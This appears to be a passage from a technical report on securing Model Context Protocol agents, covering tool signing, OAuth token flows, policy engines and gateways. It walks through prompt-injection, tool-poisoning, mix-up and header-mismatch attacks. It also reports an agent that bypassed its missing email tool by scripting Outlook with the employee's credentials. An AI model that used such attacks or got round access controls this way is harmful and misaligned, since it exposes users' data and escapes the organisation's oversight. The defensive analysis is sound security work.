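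Signing should work best against rug pulls, but the paper gives no result for signing alone against them. With all three layers, the system blocked 74% of rug pulls in a separate test, and 15% of attempts still led to an unsafe tool call. A strict signature check should reject every edit made without the developer's key, so either some of the edits in the test had valid signatures or the check wasn't strict. Jamshidi and colleagues don't explain which.

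### What MCP has adopted

The July 2026 revision of MCP doesn't require developers to sign tool definitions or clients to pin them. In April, *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) listed the lack of mandatory signing and version pinning among the protocol's weaknesses, but the changes announced with the final release in July add neither requirement. The revision does give tool lists a consistent order, which makes them easier to compare.

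The SEP-1766 proposal would add pinning by hash to the specification. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)*. MCP Hangar, whose software intercepts and checks MCP traffic, decided to build the feature without waiting for its acceptance. The July announcement doesn't mention SEP-1766.

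A broader proposal, published as an IETF Internet-Draft, would add signed messages, signed and pinned tool definitions, and detection of rug pulls. The IETF develops many internet standards, but anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so publication doesn't mean that the IETF or MCP's maintainers have endorsed the proposal.

Signing or pinning could instead arrive as an optional extension. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that new features can now develop as extensions before they enter the main specification, if they ever do. Clients would then have to decide how to treat servers that don't support the extension. During the transition, AttestMCP by default accepts unsigned servers with a warning, which leaves a new user exposed to a malicious server that doesn't sign anything. Its strict mode rejects all unsigned servers, but few existing servers would pass until their developers adopted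 the scheme.

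## Permissions and short-lived credentials

Signatures and pins help a client decide whether to trust a tool. The server must also check who sent each call, for which user, and what that user allowed. Remote MCP servers usually base this check on an access token. The damage from a stolen token depends on how many servers accept it, how many actions it permits and how soon it expires.

### How a client gets a token

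MCP takes its rules for remote servers from OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard, with which people can give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange. For a server that holds a user's files, it works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, names the permission it requires (a *scope*, here `files:read`) and links to a description of itself.
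2. That description names an *authorization server*, the service that signs users in and issues tokens. The client records this service's identifier, known as its *issuer* value.
3. The client generates a random secret. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and passes along a hash of the secret, the scope it wants and the MCP server's address.
4. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an *authorization code*, which the client can exchange for a token.
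5. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorization server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns a token. This check, called PKCE, stops a thief who has only the code.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

If the agent later tries to write a file, the server refuses again and names `files:write`, and the client asks the user for a wider token. This limits the first token's permissions. But the client should request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so its permissions tend to grow over a long task. If the server names no scope in step 1, the client requests every scope the server lists. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore warns developers against listing every possible scope and recommends starting with low-risk ones.

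### What each revision of MCP changed

The first version of MCP had none of this. In November 2024, Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let developers agree on their own methods. The rules arrived in four steps:

| Revision | Main changes | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 framework | No common way to identify callers or limit their access |
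| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens tied to one MCP server | A malicious server reuses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents, and requests for extra scopes when needed | Unverifiable client names, and stolen tokens with broad permissions |
| July 2026 | Issuer check, and client credentials tied to one authorization server | A client sends a code or credential to the wrong authorization server |

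The March framework from Model Context Protocol (MCP) left some MCP servers to sign users in and issue tokens themselves. Parecki (2025), who works on the OAuth standards, explained that the June revision moved both jobs to a dedicated authorization server. MCP's *Key Changes* (2025) lists that change, and its November edition (2025) adds the metadata documents. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the July 2026 changes as established OAuth practice applied to a setting where one client deals with many servers and authorization services.

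### Tokens for a single server

den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives an example of the attack behind the June 2025 change. A customer wants to connect to a hotel-booking server at `travel.example.com` but copies the address `traveI.example.com` from a web page, with a capital I in place of the l. The fake server has copied the real server's description of itself, including the name of the real authorization server. The customer signs in on a genuine page and approves the request. The client then sends the new token to the fake server, whose owner uses it to read the customer's data on the real one.

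Clients must now state the address of the MCP server a token is for. The client takes this address from its own connection, so a fake server can't substitute the real server's address. The authorization server records the address in the token as its *audience*, and the real server rejects a token with the wrong audience. The authorization server can also show the user the address or refuse one it doesn't recognise.

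This protection depends on the authorization server, which may ignore the address and issue an ordinary token. den.dev called the measure "best-effort" for that reason. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still describes the benefit as dependent on the authorization server's support, but it requires MCP servers to reject any token they can't confirm was meant for them.

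MCP also forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. With passthrough, one stolen token could give an attacker access to both, and the second service's logs might show the wrong caller. The server must instead obtain a separate token for the second service.

### A proxy that acts for the wrong client

A token with the right audience can still reach the wrong person. Many MCP servers are proxies for an outside service, such as a file storage company. A proxy of this kind may use one client ID at the storage company for all its users, while letting any MCP client register with the proxy itself. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can turn such a proxy into a confused deputy:

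1. A user connects a genuine client and approves the proxy's access to their files. The storage company stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that they approved the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives `attacker.com` as the address to which the proxy should return authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for this new client.
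4. The user clicks. The storage company recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, skips its consent screen and sends a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for access to the user's files. It then creates its own authorization code for the new client and sends it to `attacker.com`.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an MCP token and reaches the user's files through the proxy.

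The user approved the proxy once but never the attacker's client. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the request and can choose the secret. The audience check doesn't help either, because the attacker's token is issued for the proxy.

To stop the attack, the proxy must display its own consent page before it contacts the storage company. The page must show the client, the permissions and the return address, and the proxy must store approvals separately for each client. It must also wait for the user's approval before setting the cookie it later uses to validate the storage company's reply. Otherwise, an attacker could craft a link that skips the consent page.

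### How a client proves its name

The consent page helps only if the client's name is accurate. Under the older method, Dynamic Client Registration, a program sends its own name and return address to the authorization server. A malicious program could therefore call itself Claude Desktop, according to a 2025 Model Context Protocol post on client registration. The method also created two registrations for the same application on two computers, and anyone could flood the open registration endpoint with new entries.

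With a client ID metadata document, the client's ID is a web address, such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. The authorization server fetches the file at that address, which lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. An attacker can copy the ID but can't add `attacker.com` to the list without controlling the file. The server can also reject IDs from domains it doesn't trust. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends these documents when the client and server have no existing relationship, and the July 2026 revision deprecated the older registration method.

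The documents work less well for desktop applications, which often receive codes at a `localhost` address on the user's computer. A malicious program on that computer can present the genuine application's ID and listen there for the code, while the consent page shows the user the genuine name. The attacker first has to persuade the user to run the program, which is harder than getting them to click a link. The maintainers have discussed having the application's maker sign a short-lived statement that vouches for each copy. Under the current rules, authorization servers should show extra warnings for `localhost`-only clients, and further proof is optional.

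### Mix-up attacks

A client that uses many MCP servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, explains how the attacker can then obtain a code from an honest one:

1. The user starts to sign in to an MCP server that relies on the attacker's authorization server. The client records that authorization server and opens the browser there.
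2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to an honest authorization server, such as the one the user's employer runs. It changes the details of the request so that the honest server accepts it.
3. The user sees a genuine sign-in page and approves.
4. The honest server sends an authorization code to the client.
5. The client doesn't know about the redirect, so it sends the code to the attacker's server to exchange it for a token.

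The client sends its PKCE secret with the code, so the attacker has everything needed to get a token from the honest server. Naming the MCP server in the request doesn't help either, because the attacker handles the request first and can change the name.

In the July 2026 defence, the honest server includes its issuer value, `iss`, with the code. The client compares this with the issuer it recorded in step 1. They don't match, so the client stops before sending the code to anyone.

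The official text makes the check mandatory for clients but only recommends that authorization servers send the value:

| Did the recorded server announce that it sends `iss`? | Is `iss` in the response? | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

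The third row matters most in a mix-up attack. The client reads the announcement from the server it recorded. That server belongs to the attacker, who can leave the announcement out. The client still makes the comparison if the honest server sent `iss`. If the honest server didn't, the fourth row applies and the attack succeeds. The maintainers expect a future revision to require authorization servers to send `iss`.

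The same revision specifies that clients store their own credentials separately for each authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* prohibits clients from reusing those credentials if an MCP server moves to a different authorization server.

### State handles in the model's context

The July 2026 revision also removed sessions. Until then, a server could recognise related calls by a session ID in the message headers, hidden from the model. A shopping server now creates a *state handle*, such as a `basket_id`, and returns it in a tool's result, and the model includes it in later calls. Model Context Protocol argues that this is often more powerful than a hidden session because the model can reason about handles and pass them from one tool to another.

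The objection is that the handle now sits in the same context as web pages and other servers' tool descriptions. An attacker could inject text there that instructs the model to send them the handle or swap it for another one. Descope, which sells authentication software, points out that developers now have to provide any security they previously got from the protocol's own identifiers.

The maintainers reply that servers should never treat a handle as proof of who is calling. Servers that use authorization must verify every request, and they should store each handle with the user ID from the verified token. If an attacker called Mallory learns that the handle for Ana's basket is `b7f2` and calls the server with her own valid token, the server looks up `mallory:b7f2` and finds nothing.

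This protects against the theft of a handle, but not against its misuse by Ana's own agent. If Ana has two baskets open, injected text could make her agent add an item to the wrong one. The server would authorize the request because it carries her token and both baskets belong to her. The protection also depends on the server using authorization. A server that can't verify the user can only make handles hard to guess and let them expire.

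### How many servers check their callers

Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 MCP specification. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix of more than 5,200 open-source servers, found that 8.5% used OAuth, which is the best-known figure on actual use. It also found that 88% required credentials and 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, so many servers without OAuth still use another form of authentication. Some of these servers probably run locally, where MCP advises against the OAuth flow. Astrix also reported that 79% of API keys reached servers through environment variables, which is roughly what MCP recommends for local servers. The keys' long life is a greater concern than how they are delivered, because a stolen key works until somebody replaces it.

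The origin of another common figure, that 38% of servers have no authentication, is less clear. Some accounts credit it to the security company Adversa AI, but a post on the programmers' site DEV Community (2026) credits Adversa AI only with a count of reported vulnerabilities and attributes the 38% to an unnamed "500+ server scan". That scan may be one of a series by Kai, a self-described autonomous AI security researcher, who reported no authentication on 30% of servers. thevibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, apparently based on another scan in the series, gives 41%. Kai also wrote on DEV Community (2026) that Adversa AI had featured the research in its monthly digest, which could explain why some accounts credit the company. None of this confirms the 38%, so the figure is weak evidence.

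Newer figures also show many MCP servers running without authentication. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (June 2026) reports that an internet scan by Censys found 12,520 reachable MCP services, most of them unauthenticated. It also cites a separate study in which about 40% of remote servers exposed their tools without authentication. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Deficit* describes an earlier search in which the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers, checked 119 by hand, and gained access to all 119. Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* reports hundreds more servers without authorization.

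These searches measure different things. Knostic and Bitsight searched for exposed servers, so their results can't show what share of all servers is exposed. A scan may also count a server as open because it reveals its tool list to anyone, even if it requires a token to run a tool, which thevibeish notes is common. Revealing the list is a smaller problem than letting anyone run the tools, though an attacker can learn what the server can do from names such as `delete_subscription`. At least a large minority of remote servers probably reveal their tools to strangers, but the figures don't show how many would also let strangers run them.

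### Credentials issued for one task

A company can be stricter than MCP with its own agents. In the registry design of Narajala and colleagues, an agent gets a credential for a tool only when it needs one, an approach known as *just-in-time* provisioning. For the document summariser in their running example, the process is:

1. The agent asks to run the summariser and presents the login token from its own registration.
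2. The framework verifies the token, reads the agent's ID from it and checks the agent's list of allowed tools.
3. The access service checks its policies against the agent's role, the requested action, the time of day, the number of requests so far and the summariser's current trust score.
4. If the policies allow the request, the credential service produces a short-lived credential and gives it to the agent.
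5. The agent calls the summariser with the credential, which later expires.
6. The monitoring service logs every step.

Step 4 is the weak point. Narajala and colleagues say the credential could be a token limited to one tool and action, or "an API key fetched from a vault". The token carries its own limits and expiry time, but an ordinary API key usually has neither, so it keeps working after the agent should have stopped using it, unless the vault creates a new key for each request and revokes it afterwards. The summariser's registry entry specifies an API key, so even the paper's main example may not have the short-lived credential that the design is meant to provide.

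The agent also receives the credential itself. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and Narajala and colleagues don't say which part handles the credential. If the software attaches it to the request without placing it in the model's context, injected text can't make the model repeat it. If it does enter the context, a poisoned tool description could instruct the model to hand it over, much as the description of Invariant Labs' `add` tool did with an SSH key. A short lifetime would then offer limited protection, because an attacker's server could use the credential within seconds. The limits on which tool it opens and what it permits would matter more.

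### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Other designs never give the agent the credential for the service it uses. Under MCP's rules, the client holds a token for the MCP server, and the server obtains a separate token for any service behind it. If the agent leaks its token, an attacker can use the MCP server's tools but can't use the token to access the service behind it directly.

A server can also hold a fixed API key for the service. This is simpler, but Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* warns that it doesn't distinguish between callers' roles, so some callers may get more access than they need. Trend Micro considers it safest in theory for the client to keep a temporary OAuth token in a vault and pass that instead, if the developer implements this correctly.

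| Design | What the agent holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time, limited token | A token for one tool and action | Perform that action until the token expires |
| Just-in-time, ordinary API key | The tool's key | Use the tool until somebody replaces the key |
| MCP server obtains its own token | A token for the MCP server | Call the MCP server's tools, within the token's scopes |
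| Gateway adds the credential | A login for the gateway | Make the calls the gateway allows that agent |

A small change could move Narajala and colleagues' design towards the last row. The summariser's registry entry already contains a placeholder for the key, `${JIT_API_KEY}`, which a trusted component could fill in after the request leaves the agent.

None of these designs stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. An attacker who can't steal the key to an email account may still persuade the agent to send an email from it.

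### Rules for individual calls

A scope such as `files:write` may allow writing to any file at any time. A policy engine can apply narrower rules to each call. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding one to ETDI, their scheme for signed tool definitions. They suggest either Amazon's service for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, or Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose open-source engine with its own rule language.

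The engine receives a description of the request with four parts: who is acting (the *principal*), the action, the resource and the context. This illustrative rule in Cedar lets a support assistant send email only within the company:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-assistant",
  action == Action::"SendEmail",
  resource == Tool::"email"
)
when {
  context.userDepartment == "support" &&
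  ["example.com"].containsAll(context.recipientDomains)
};
```

Suppose the agent tries to send a message to a colleague with a copy to an outsider. The request, in simplified form, is:

```json
{
  "principal": "Agent::support-assistant",
  "action": "Action::SendEmail",
  "resource": "Tool::email",
  "context": {
    "userDepartment": "support",
    "recipientDomains": ["example.com", "attacker.example"]
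  }
}
```

The second domain isn't on the rule's list, so the condition fails. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the email isn't sent. The same rule would stop Invariant Labs' shadowing attack on an email tool if the attacker's address were outside the company. The software that builds the request must read the domains from the email itself, because a manipulated model could supply the wrong ones.

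Bhatt and colleagues use the engine somewhat differently. In their pseudocode, the principal is the tool, and the rule determines whether that tool may, for example, read a particular annual report for a particular user. The engine checks this only once, before the tool runs, so the tool's code could then open other files without another check. They acknowledge that someone would have to certify that the client and server send every access through the engine. A company can hardly arrange that for a stranger's remote server.

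The design also has the MCP server forward the user's token to the tool. If the tool is a separate service, MCP forbids this passthrough, so the server would need a second token.

### Checks on chains of calls

Two calls can be harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent may have good reasons to read salary files and to send emails, but the company might not want it to do one straight after the other. ETDI's *call stack verification* keeps a record of the calls in a session and checks each new one against it. A policy can:

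- allow or block particular pairs of tools
- stop a tool with few permissions from calling one with more
- forbid loops, in which a tool ends up calling itself
- limit how deep a chain can go and how often a tool can run

The idea comes from ordinary programs, where one function calls another. MCP tools rarely call each other. A tool returns its result to the model, which chooses the next tool, so the verifier has to infer a chain from the order of the calls.

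Rules about the order of tool calls are hard to set. If a policy blocks `send_email` directly after `read_salaries`, it won't apply when an agent calls a weather tool in between. A stricter policy could block all emails for the rest of the session once the agent reads a salary file, but that would also block unrelated emails. A ban on loops could also stop ordinary work, such as searching for a document, reading it and searching again.

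Writing the rules also takes effort. With 50 tools, there are 2,450 ordered pairs (50 × 49), though an administrator could group similar ones. Since the July 2026 revision, MCP has no sessions to mark where a chain of calls begins and ends, so the host or gateway has to decide which calls belong to the same task.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that each policy check adds a delay and that writing and debugging policies takes expertise, but they give no measurements of either. They suggest storing some decisions for reuse, which saves time but could let a permission outlast the conditions that justified it.

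Even with well-written rules, a policy engine evaluates only the request, not the reason for it. Suppose a user asks the support assistant to email a customer list to a colleague, Dana. The next day, the assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions to email the same list to Dana, whose account an attacker now controls. The two requests are identical, so the engine either allows both or denies both.

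ETDI's request includes a purpose, but only the one stated for the call. If the model supplies it, the hidden text can influence it too. If the host copies it from the user's original instruction, something still has to judge whether emailing the list serves that purpose, and a fixed rule can't do this because it can't interpret ordinary language. The company could require the user to confirm each email, but this only works if the user sees and reads the full message.

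## How a gateway handles a tool call

A gateway sits between agents and tools, and handles token checks, access rules and logging in one place. The agent's client connects to the gateway as it would to any MCP server, and the gateway then acts as a client of the real servers. Without a gateway, a company would have to build these functions into each of its tool servers, and it couldn't add them to servers that outsiders run.

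### One call, step by step

Suppose a coding agent needs to read a bug report on GitHub, and its company sends all MCP traffic through a gateway. Products combine the steps in different ways, but a thorough gateway does the following:

1. **Connection.** The agent's client connects to the gateway's address instead of the GitHub server's. The encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the gateway can read the whole message.
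2. **Authentication.** The gateway checks the client's token or key. This shows which agent is calling and, if the token names a user, whom the agent is working for. It doesn't show whether hidden text has already manipulated the model.
3. **Tool list.** When the client asks for the available tools, the gateway collects the definitions from the servers behind it and removes those this agent may not use. It has the full text of every definition, so it can also compare each one with a pinned hash.
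4. **Policy decision.** The model chooses a tool called `get_issue`, and the client sends the call. The gateway gives its policy engine the agent's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, and the engine permits or denies the call.
5. **Inspection of the arguments.** The gateway searches the arguments for text that shouldn't leave the company, such as passwords. Here it finds only a repository name and an issue number.
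6. **Credential.** The gateway takes a GitHub token from an encrypted store and attaches it to the request. The agent never holds this token.
7. **Forwarding.** The gateway sends the request to the GitHub server over a new connection. It knows the server's address but not what the server's code does.
8. **Inspection of the result.** The text of the bug report comes back. The gateway can pass it on, remove parts of it or block it.
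9. **Logging.** The gateway records who called which tool, with which arguments, and what happened.

A gateway has to check each call even if it has already removed forbidden tools from the agent's tool list. Text from an attacker can name a tool that the agent never received, and the client may still send the call. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that blocks such calls before they reach the server, returns an error, and logs the attempt.

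Authentication can also have gaps. The open-source project agentgateway used to check a token's issuer and audience only if the token contained those fields, so a token without them passed. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.5 rejects such a token if the administrator has set expected values for the fields.

A gateway on the path to the tools receives the calls but not the user's request or the model's reasoning, so it can't tell whether the user wanted a given call. A company can also send its model traffic through a gateway, which then has the user's messages and earlier tool results as evidence for judging the call. However, that gateway handles much more private text.

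Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lists eight points at which software can check an agent, from startup to shutdown. According to agentgateway (2026), its gateway directly covers four of them: before and after each model call and each tool call.

### Brett's prototype

*Simplified and Secure MCP Gateways for Enterprise AI Integration* (Brett, 2025) describes an early gateway built mostly from open-source software. The gateway lets a company offer its own MCP servers to outside AI applications without exposing the servers to the internet or writing sign-in code for each one.

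| Part | Software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Traefik | Receives requests from the internet and limits how many a client can send |
| Sign-in service | Custom code | Handles OAuth with providers such as GitHub and Google, and checks tokens |
| Intrusion detection | CrowdSec | Blocks clients that behave suspiciously and requests that look like web attacks |
| Tunnel | Pangolin and WireGuard | Carries requests to a private server over an encrypted link |
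| Tool servers | Two simple MCP servers | Run the tools, with no authentication of their own |

The gateway handles the usual OAuth exchange for both servers. It rejects any request without a token and directs the client to the authorization server. After the user signs in, for example with a GitHub account, the client repeats the request with the token. Traefik then verifies the token with the sign-in service and forwards the request to the tool server.

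In the published configuration, the gateway passes the user's identity to the server in a plain header, `X-Forwarded-User`. Anyone who could reach the server directly could set the same header, so the server can trust it only if every request must pass through the gateway.

In Brett's qualitative evaluation, the gateway rejected requests with missing or invalid tokens, and its rate limits and CrowdSec blocked excessive traffic. The paper gives no figures for delay, wrongly blocked requests or successful attacks.

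Brett also says the design mitigates tool poisoning through traffic filtering and intrusion detection, but describes no test with a poisoned tool. The prototype's filters may miss this attack because they check for web attacks and unusual traffic, while a poisoned description can be an ordinary English sentence in a normal message. Brett leaves detection rules for MCP-specific threats to future work. The prototype does show that a gateway can add a login to servers that lack one, which is useful because many run without authentication.

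### A separate zone or an existing API gateway

Many companies already have an *API gateway*, a proxy that controls access to their web services. Narajala and Habler (2025), in *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, compare reusing it with building a separate security zone for MCP:

| | Dedicated security zone | Existing API gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | MCP servers and their supporting services run in a restricted part of the network with its own firewall rules and monitoring | MCP servers run behind the gateway that protects the company's other services |
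| Advantages | Strong isolation, and easier proof of compliance | Same policies for every service, and possibly faster to set up |
| Disadvantages | More complexity and more work to operate | Depends on the gateway's features and configuration, and may need extra MCP-specific checks |
| Best suited to | Organisations with strict requirements, such as banks and hospitals | Organisations with mature API management |

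The two arrangements solve different problems, so a company can combine them. The zone's firewall can block traffic that would bypass the gateway, while the gateway controls which calls pass. Narajala and Habler also describe a third arrangement, in which MCP servers run in containers on a platform such as Kubernetes and the platform's network rules separate them.

An ordinary API gateway often applies its rules to web addresses. This works poorly for MCP, because a client can send every call to the same address, whether the call reads a record or deletes one. Narajala and Habler therefore want the gateway to interpret MCP messages. It should reject messages that break the protocol, search descriptions, arguments and results for suspicious patterns, and limit requests by user and endpoint.

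### Tool names in the headers

Before the July 2026 revision, a proxy had to read the body of each message to learn which tool it called. Clients must now copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, where ordinary load balancers and API gateways can easily read them. But this means that a request names its tool twice, and the names may differ, as in this invented and shortened example:

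```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_issue
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"delete_repository",
           "arguments":{"repository":"billing"}}}
```

A gateway that reads only the headers would let this through as a harmless request for a bug report, and a server that reads only the body would then delete the billing repository. Model Context Protocol therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject the request if they disagree or a required header is missing. The code for this error is -32020 in the final revision.

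Older versions of the protocol don't require the comparison, so an attacker could try to avoid it by using one. Model Context Protocol advises gateways that base their rules on the copied headers to check the version number first. If the number is missing or too old, the gateway should reject the request.

Servers can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. In one example, a server marks the `region` parameter of the database tool `execute_sql`, and the client adds `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1` to the call. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, notes that a gateway can then route and limit requests by values such as region or customer.

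Even when the header and body match, the gateway or server has to check whether this user may access that customer's data. If hidden text causes the model to use another customer's ID, the same wrong ID appears in both places. Servers shouldn't mark passwords or personal data for copying into headers, which proxies and logging systems can read.

According to agentgateway, platform teams now ask whether a plain load balancer could replace an MCP gateway. A load balancer could enforce a rule that depends only on the tool's name. Enforcing a rule about the email addresses in a message, or about the text a tool returns, still requires software that reads the body.

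### What current gateways inspect

agentgateway can inspect text on the path to the tools and on the path to the model. On the tool path, it can consult an outside policy service before and after each call. agentgateway's *Release notes* explain that this service can base its decision on the tool and its arguments. On the model path, administrators can set up *guards*, which search the conversation using text patterns, an outside moderation service or the company's own code. Depending on its type, a guard can block text, mask it or only record what it found.

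In version 1.5, guards read tool results only if an administrator asked for it. By December 2026, agentgateway's *About guardrails* listed tool results among the text that guards read by default:

| Text | Do guards read it by default? |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes |
| User's and model's messages | Yes, except in streamed replies |
| Tool results sent to the model | Yes |
| Tool arguments | No |

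This default offers limited protection. An administrator still has to set up a guard, and a guard that scans for credit card numbers won't detect an instruction to forward the user's email. The check runs when the agent sends the result to the model, by which point the agent's software has already received the text.

The gap for arguments matters more. In Invariant Labs' demonstration with the `add` tool, the stolen SSH key left the computer inside an argument, which a guard with default settings wouldn't read. Administrators can set the guard to read arguments, but masking part of one may produce invalid JSON.

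Many applications stream a model's reply, displaying it as the model writes it. Guards skip streamed replies unless an administrator turns the check on. Even then, if a guard is set to mask secrets, the gateway passes them on unmasked, without an error or a log entry. Administrators have to choose blocking instead, which ends the reply.

Tuskira's gateway focuses on permissions. Each agent has a key and a profile that lists its tools, and the sample profile for automated builds allows only one tool. Pogorelec warns that, by default, the caller can name any profile in a header unless the administrator has tied the key to one. Someone who steals an untied key could then choose the profile with the most access.

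The open-source Envoy AI Gateway can limit which of a server's features a route offers. It also tracks which features each server supports, so it doesn't advertise one that no reachable server provides.

### Delay and false alarms

How long inspection takes depends mainly on the method. agentgateway's estimates are less than 1 millisecond for matching a text pattern and 50 to 200 milliseconds for calling an outside moderation service. If an agent makes 20 requests to its model during a task and the gateway sends each one to the outside service, the checks add 1 to 4 seconds, and checking the replies as well could double that.

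Guards also make streamed replies arrive in chunks. Agentgateway holds back the text until it has 1,024 bytes, checks it, and then releases it, so a short reply arrives all at once. If a guard blocks a later part of a long reply, the user has already received the earlier parts.

These figures don't measure how many attacks a gateway stops or how many legitimate calls it blocks. In tests outside a gateway, the second language model in Jamshidi and colleagues' defence blocked more attacks, but the agent ran more slowly and completed fewer tasks. Running the same check in a gateway would probably involve a similar trade-off.

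A company can measure false alarms on its own traffic with agentgateway's audit mode, in which a guard records what it would have flagged but lets the text pass unchanged. An administrator can review the flagged text and adjust the guard before turning on blocking. Audit mode doesn't remove the delay from the guard's check, and if an outside service fails, the gateway still rejects the request by default.

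Missed attacks are harder to measure because ordinary traffic may not contain any attacks. The company would have to plant poisoned tools and results in some of the agent's tasks, then run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the gateway.

### What the logs should contain

A gateway is a natural place for an audit log because it handles calls from many agents to many servers. The NSA recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It also recommends that logs connect a sequence of actions across sessions and show failed authorization and malformed requests.

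Logging the exact parameters of a tool call helps investigators, but the parameters can contain secrets. Narajala and Habler suggest removing sensitive data before logging them, and recording only the status and similar details of each response. Tuskira's demonstration setup instead stores up to 1 MiB of each model request and response, though one setting turns this off. An attacker who gained access to that log would have the company's prompts and code.

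Storing only a hash of the result is a compromise. If investigators later find a copy of a web page that the agent read, they can use the hash to confirm that the page is the same. If the page has changed and nobody kept a copy, they can't recover the hidden instructions from the hash.

Some gateways record details that help in investigating particular attacks. Envoy AI Gateway logs the name of each tool. Since version 1.6, agentgateway can also log the tool lists that servers return, according to its *Release notes*. After a rug pull, these logs could show when a tool's description changed and which agents received the new one.

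One task may leave log entries in the host, the gateway and several servers. The July 2026 revision standardises the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, which, according to Model Context Protocol, lets monitoring software follow one call through all these systems. Narajala and Habler also recommend storing logs so that tampering is evident and sending them to the company's central security monitoring system.

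### Calls that never reach the gateway

A gateway can only check traffic that passes through it. When a host starts an MCP server on the user's computer, the two can exchange messages without using the network. An agent that can run commands or open network connections may not need MCP.

*Your Agent Has a Side Door* (bengreenberg) describes an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company hadn't given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook on the employee's computer, using the employee's access. It could also have used a browser with an open webmail session or an access token stored on the computer. The company's MCP rules would not have applied to any of these routes.

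The gateway's credential store offers some protection. If only the gateway has the token for an email service, an agent that connects to the service directly has nothing to log in with. This doesn't help if the agent can use the employee's own login, as it did here. The company would then have to limit what the agent can run, or have the email service distinguish between the agent and the employee.

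The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to approved addresses, which would block many direct connections to outside services. It also advises organisations to scan their networks regularly for unapproved MCP servers. Neither measure would have stopped the Outlook script, because Outlook's connection to the mail service is legitimate.

### One store for every credential

Keeping credentials away from agents means collecting them somewhere else. In a series on agentgateway's blog, Christian Posta describes the result as a vault that holds every user's tokens for GitHub, Slack and other services. An attacker who breaks into the vault could get everyone's credentials, rather than only those in one agent's settings file.

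Posta's preferred protection splits the work between two programs. One holds the encrypted tokens but can't decrypt them without authorization from the other, which has no access to the tokens. Each decryption needs a new, short-lived permission, so an attacker who takes over the first program can't decrypt the whole store at once. The attacker might still capture tokens as the gateway uses them for live calls. The original version relied on Amazon's key management service and ran into scaling limits, and Posta has since proposed a variant.

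Simpler mistakes can expose credentials too. Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported that the MCP server configuration in Docker Desktop stored sensitive information in plain text, where another program on the same computer could read it. Docker said this affected only a beta version.

### Flaws in the gateways themselves

Docker's gateway runs MCP servers in containers, which should keep a malicious server away from the rest of the computer. A flaw, CVE-2026-55887, let an attacker remove that protection. The gateway used a label inside the server's container image to build the command that starts the container. It didn't check the label first, so an attacker could use it to add their own options to the command.

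According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), these options could give the container access to the computer's files and full administrator rights, and let the attacker execute code outside it. The victim had to use the attacker's image, either by naming it directly or through a catalogue that included it. Eventus Security's *Docker MCP Gateway Vulnerability Bypasses Container Isolation* rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and lists versions from 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2 as affected. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) confirms that Docker has issued a fix.

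An earlier flaw in the same gateway let a malicious web page use the tools behind it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), the victim only had to visit the page or be served a malicious advertisement. The gateway was vulnerable when it accepted network connections, but not in its default mode.

Other flaws arise when a gateway checks something different from what the server receives. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three that agentgateway has since fixed:

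- **Arguments that spill over.** The gateway can turn a tool call into a request to an ordinary web service. A tool argument could change parts of that request beyond its own value, such as the path or the headers. Another researcher found the same kind of flaw in three other gateways: Higress, LiteLLM and Unla.
- **Requests that are too long.** To save memory, the gateway gave its access rules only the beginning of a large request but forwarded all of it. An attacker could add padding so that the forbidden text came after the part that the rules examined.
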